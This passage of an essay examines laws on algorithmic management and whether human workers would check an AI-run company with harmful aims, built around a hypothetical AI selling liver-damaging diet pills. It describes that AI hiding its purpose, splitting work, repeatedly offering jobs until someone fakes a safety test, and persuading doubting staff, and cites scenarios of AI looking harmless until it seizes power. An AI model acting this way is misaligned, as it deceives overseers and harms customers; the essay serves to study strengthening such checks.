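The EU's AI Act applies more widely than the directive, which doesn't cover a bank clerk or an employed warehouse picker. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT* explains that the Act classes AI used for recruitment, performance monitoring and decisions about employment terms as high-risk. Employers must tell workers about these systems and assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee them. But unlike the directive, the Act has no rule that protects overseers from dismissal.

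These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the Act also doesn't cover tools that fall outside its definition of AI. A rule that sets next week's picking target at the average of this week's rates might be too simple to count, although it could put as much pressure on pickers as a sophisticated model. Data protection law has a different gap, because a company can process personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets.

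The Commission's proposed Quality Jobs Act may close some of these gaps. On 30 November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. They want it to include a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. After the Commission adopts the proposal, the European Parliament and national governments must still agree on a text, so workers can't rely on it yet.

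California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to tell workers in writing what their quotas are and what happens if they miss them. An employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota that it didn't disclose, or one that leaves no time for breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of her first complaint about a quota in a given year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

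This comes closer to a right to disobey than anything in the AI Act, because a picker can miss an unlawful target without persuading anyone first. It is also easier to use than a general right to refuse harmful work, because she can compare a written quota with the time she needs for a break. However, it protects her own health and does not protect the public.

In June 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it didn't have fixed quotas. The dispute shows why a law like this has to define a quota carefully. If software compares workers with each other and warns the slowest, they have a speed they must reach even if nobody ever wrote down a number.

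### Consulting workers first

Overrides and appeals come after software has made a decision. Workers could also help shape a system before their employer introduces it, when changing it is cheaper and nobody has to disobey it. An OECD experiment in three German firms found that consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology while improving job quality, according to Aloisi and De Stefano.

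This result should reassure employers who expect consultation to be expensive, but it comes from only three firms. German law also gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, a say over technology that monitors staff. Managers there may be used to negotiating, and staff may speak more freely because a council can back them. The same meetings could achieve much less in a company where workers fear losing their jobs.

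Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation is too weak if the company tells workers about a system only shortly before installing it. They want collective bargaining over whether and how the company introduces it. Bargaining would let workers withhold their agreement, a power that British call-centre staff mostly lacked when employers consulted them after deciding to adopt scoring software.

Even strong bargaining might not protect outsiders. A company and its staff could agree on a comfortable call target and a generous bonus for keeping subscribers, and both would gain while confused customers kept paying. To test whether consulting workers helps, researchers would have to show them a system that treats workers well and customers badly, and record whether anyone brings up the customers.

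## Would human workers check an AI-run organisation with harmful aims?

Staff might also strike a comfortable bargain with an AI employer at the customers' expense. Even so, there is a hopeful argument that people would get in the way if an AI ran an organisation for a harmful purpose. It has four premises:

1. A large harmful project needs many people.
2. Some of them will notice the harm.
3. Some of those who notice will refuse to take part, or will report it.
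4. Their refusals or reports will stop the project or expose it.

A hypothetical AI agent runs a company that sells diet pills. Its only aim is profit, and it keeps selling the pills although its own data show that they damage some customers' livers. It employs packers, drivers, phone staff and a chemist who tests each batch. No study has put people in this position, so any conclusion about how these workers would act is an inference from evidence on companies' software.

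### Do harmful projects still need people?

The best arguments that harmful projects have needed many people come from writers who fear that this need will soon disappear. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states and economies serve people tolerably well partly because they can't run without them. Citizens can vote and boycott, but a state also needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that does too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from may lose the army's support. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security forces.

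Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that coup leaders have always needed human supporters, but that AI systems loyal to a leader could replace those supporters.

The nearest real example that Kulveit and colleagues give is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it can ignore them more easily. But an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, so it isn't evidence of what happens when a state no longer depends on people at all.

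For the pill company, it matters which workers are replaced as well as how many. Language models can already do much of the work of an accounts department, a marketing team or a phone line, and those jobs reveal the most about what a company is doing. Robots are further behind, so the last human workers might be the packers and drivers, who know the least about the company's activities.

The software that takes over office jobs might refuse to do harm. In the die-roll experiment, language models agreed to cheat far more often than people did, but some newer models are stricter. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories, while other leading models did so when told to. An AI employer that could choose its models would presumably choose one that would comply.

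Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's ability to organise. He argues that they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, perhaps even before the most capable systems arrive.

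Jedlička is right that nobody should assume people will stay passive, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why opposition might fail. Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose business to those that don't, unions lose leverage when an employer can use AI instead, and a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest. Jedlička uses historical comparisons to widen the range of possible futures, and we can't infer from them how often resistance would succeed. Most of the resistance that researchers have recorded among workers under algorithmic management concerned their own pay and conditions. Even a very large campaign against job losses to AI might not protect anyone from the pills.

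### Would anyone notice?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how a harmful objective could be hard to recognise. He argues that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and a police force under enough pressure to improve its figures may suppress complaints. In his account, people will correct these measures for a while, but the system will eventually become too complicated for them to correct without relying on more machine learning. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

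At the pill company, an AI manager that has to reduce complaints might make the complaints line hard to reach if that cost less than changing the pills. Staff would see the number of complaints fall and might feel proud of it.

Whether the staff noticed would depend largely on what they could see in their work. Case managers at naviHealth talked to the patients whose care was ending, whereas the people who labelled images for Project Maven saw only buildings and trees. A woman answering the pill company's phones would hear about customers with jaundice, and the chemist might find the cause, but the packers would see only boxes. An employer can hide its purpose from staff more easily than it can hide an injury from the person who has it, so customers might notice too, though they would still have to connect the injury to the pills.

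Christiano also describes a worse case, in which AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They would make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as people could still shut them down. Workers would then have nothing to object to until it was too late. He adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. When workers correct an AI manager's mistakes, as the baristas did with Mona, they also make it look more reliable than it is.

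Carl Shulman, replying under Christiano's post, doubted that the world would stay for long in the middle stage, where AI pursues bad proxies and people still have some power. If people have AI that is fairly well aligned with what they want, he argued, they will use it to undo the damage. If they have lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano expected a longer middle stage, but agreed that it could be short in calendar time, and suggested about a year between things going wrong and AI taking over by force. (He thought it more likely than not that people would avoid catastrophe altogether.)

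If that is roughly right, workers may be too slow to check the organisation. At naviHealth, about two years passed between the first internal complaints and the company relaxing some of its rules. But Shulman also imagined AI taking over some countries and not others. Workers in the countries it took over might then still have a foreign government to report to.

### Why refusal seldom stops a project

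Suppose the AI tries to get someone to fake a safety test, and 90% of the people who could do it would refuse. It offers the job to one person after another until somebody accepts. If they decide independently, the chance that someone accepts is 65% within ten offers (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 90% within 22. If 99% would refuse, it takes 230 offers to reach 90%. These refusal rates are only illustrative, but software could easily make 22 offers.

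Software that sets personalised pay could shorten the search for a willing worker. If it can identify people with a 50% chance of accepting, because they need the money or have taken doubtful jobs before, four offers give a 94% chance that at least one person accepts. The search also gets easier over time, because objectors leave and their replacements may mind less.

Refusal works better when few people can do the job. If only ten chemists have the right licence and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35%. If they all belong to a professional body that would expel anyone who faked a test, they might all refuse. A strike similarly turns many separate decisions into one. In both cases the refusers have to be hard to replace, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such workers rarer.

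People who refuse to join the project can also report it. Suppose the project needs 20 people who know its purpose, and 90% of those asked refuse. The AI will need to make about 200 offers on average, and about 180 people will turn it down knowing what it plans. If each of them has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 84%. An AI that describes its project honestly to recruits is therefore quite likely to be caught, even though it will probably fill every job, so it would do much better to hide the purpose.

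### How few reports are enough

A single report can expose a project that hundreds of refusals would only delay. If 300 people work on it and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing the harm and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95%. Here is how that changes when AI replaces most of the staff, or when the employer splits up the work so that each person sees very little:

| People involved | Chance that each notices and reports | Chance of at least one report |
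|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.01% | 26% |

Splitting the work may require extra people, so the last row has ten times as many. Even then, the project is much less likely to be exposed than one with 300 people who can see what they are doing.

The 1% figure is invented, and none of the studies of workers described so far measured the true one. Researchers could estimate it from past corporate frauds by counting how many employees knew and how many of those told an outsider. The estimate would probably be too high because it would leave out frauds that nobody exposed.

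The calculation also assumes that workers decide independently, but people in the same company hear the same explanations. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI's account of the liver cases satisfies everybody, so nobody reports. If it doesn't, each worker has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance is still 1%, but the chance of exposure falls from 95% to 50%. Hiring more people can make up for each worker's fear of reporting, but it can't raise the chance of exposure above 50%, because if everyone believes the AI's account, the new workers will too.

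Somebody also has to act on the report. If only one report in ten gets a serious response, the 95% in the first row falls to 26%. Authorities may have good reason to ignore most reports, since many will be mistaken. Imagine 1,000 AI-run companies with 300 workers each, only one of which is harmful. If each worker at the harmless companies has a 0.1% chance of making a mistaken report, the authorities will get about 300 false reports and three true ones.

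Inspectors can improve their odds of finding the harmful company by counting the reports about each company. Only about four of the harmless companies would produce three or more reports, while the harmful one would have a 58% chance of doing so. An inspector could easily look into five companies. But this works only if the reports all reach the same office. An employer with workers in several countries might never come to any one inspector's attention.

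### Could an AI talk its workers round?

An AI manager could also try to persuade a worker that her doubts are mistaken, and AI is now very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policies. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

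In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, so the AI can influence what people do with their own money, at least when the amounts are very small.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of facts it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a human's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. So if the woman on the pill company's phones asks about the jaundiced customers, the AI could quickly answer with three dozen claims about base rates, alcohol and other medicines, and she would have trouble checking any of them.

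AI has been much less persuasive outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign of AI persuasion in that year's American midterm elections. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. He argues that this is because study participants have agreed to listen, while voters can ignore the message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence.

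*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 21 points. Because that conversation came at the end, some of its effect may have worn off later.

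Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. An employer can, because a worker who ignores her manager's messages may lose her shifts. That makes her more like a study participant than like a voter who can ignore campaign texts, so the reassuring results about elections don't carry over well to workplaces.

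When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an AI manager may not need a lasting effect, because it can repeat the conversation whenever a worker's doubts return and may only need to persuade her to work the next shift.

It is harder to judge whether workers would resist if they knew what the AI was doing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues. A simple label made little difference, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60. In *Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken its effect. The topics may explain the difference, since facts can do more to settle whether a conspiracy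 happened than whether a policy is wise. A claim about liver damage is also factual, so a warning alone might not protect the phone staff.

People also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it. Workers who think this about an AI manager may not bother to object, and so become easier to convince.

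None of these experiments tested whether people would disbelieve something they had seen for themselves, or help hurt somebody. Most people know little about economic policy and lose nothing by changing their minds about it. A chemist who has found a toxin in a sample should be harder to persuade. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

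Outsiders can use persuasion too. Costello and colleagues found that an AI could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory, but a later correction reversed the effect. A union or a newspaper could offer the pill company's staff the same kind of correction if it knew what the AI had told them.

### What could strengthen the check

Distrust of AI bosses should make workers slightly more likely to resist harmful aims. People followed unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less often than from a human one, and workers who feel no loyalty to their employer may find it easier to report wrongdoing. But an AI could usually avoid giving unethical instructions by relying on bonuses and small tasks that look harmless.

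If AI can do union members' work, their power to strike will shrink, because it depends on their being hard to replace. Unions could still pool information from their members, but workers in different jobs, such as packers, drivers and phone staff, would need a private way to communicate, like the one the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to provide.

The press can act when managers won't, as naviHealth's staff found, but reporters need documents or several witnesses whose accounts agree, and both are scarce when work is split into separate tasks. The law can protect people who report harm, although most of the rules on algorithmic management cover harm to workers, not to the public.

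Professional duties may be more useful than any of these because they help at several stages. Professionals can compare a decision with their standards, as naviHealth's therapists could with Medicare's rules, so they are more likely to notice that something is wrong. They also have a selfish reason to refuse, because they can lose their licence for going along with it, and they can report it to a professional body.

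Governments could extend this by requiring a licensed person to approve certain steps, such as releasing a batch of pills, even when AI could do the whole job. The requirement would have to apply to every company, because one that kept a chemist voluntarily would have higher costs than its competitors. The approval could also become a formality, and a chemist who had approved a bad batch might be the person least willing to admit it later.

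### Would people at the top do better?

Organisations run by people have done enormous harm with plenty of human help. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes, and acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to genocide. A great many of the participants must have known what they were doing, so a project's need for people is not much of a guarantee that it won't do harm.

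Kulveit and colleagues themselves make the more modest claim that systems which depend on people eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. This dependence protects the people a system relies on much better than it protects anyone else. A tobacco company has to keep its workers and customers alive for a while, but it can make large profits from a product that kills customers decades later.

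Christiano likewise expects people to argue in good faith about whether AI systems' purposes are really worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The pill company's customers might fare no better under a human chief executive who cared only about profit. That executive would have the same reason to keep selling the pills, and the staff would face the same incentives.

An AI-run company might even be easier to stop in some ways. Its staff may be less inclined to protect their boss, and its instructions are more likely to be in writing, where an investigator could read them unless the AI had deleted or disguised them. It may also have a human owner who can switch it off, although this doesn't help if the owner is happy with the profits. Andon Labs can overrule Luna at any time, whereas a board may take years to act against a popular chief executive.

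The main disadvantage is that there may be no human at the top who could turn against the organisation. In a human-run company, at least a few people have to know the whole plan, and any of them may fall out with the others, fear prison or come to think the plan is wrong. If only the AI knows the plan, no human can leak it. A law could require every AI-run company to name a person who understands what it is doing and can go to prison for it. The AI would probably look for someone willing to take the salary without asking many questions and, given the likely rate of refusal, might find one after only a few offers.
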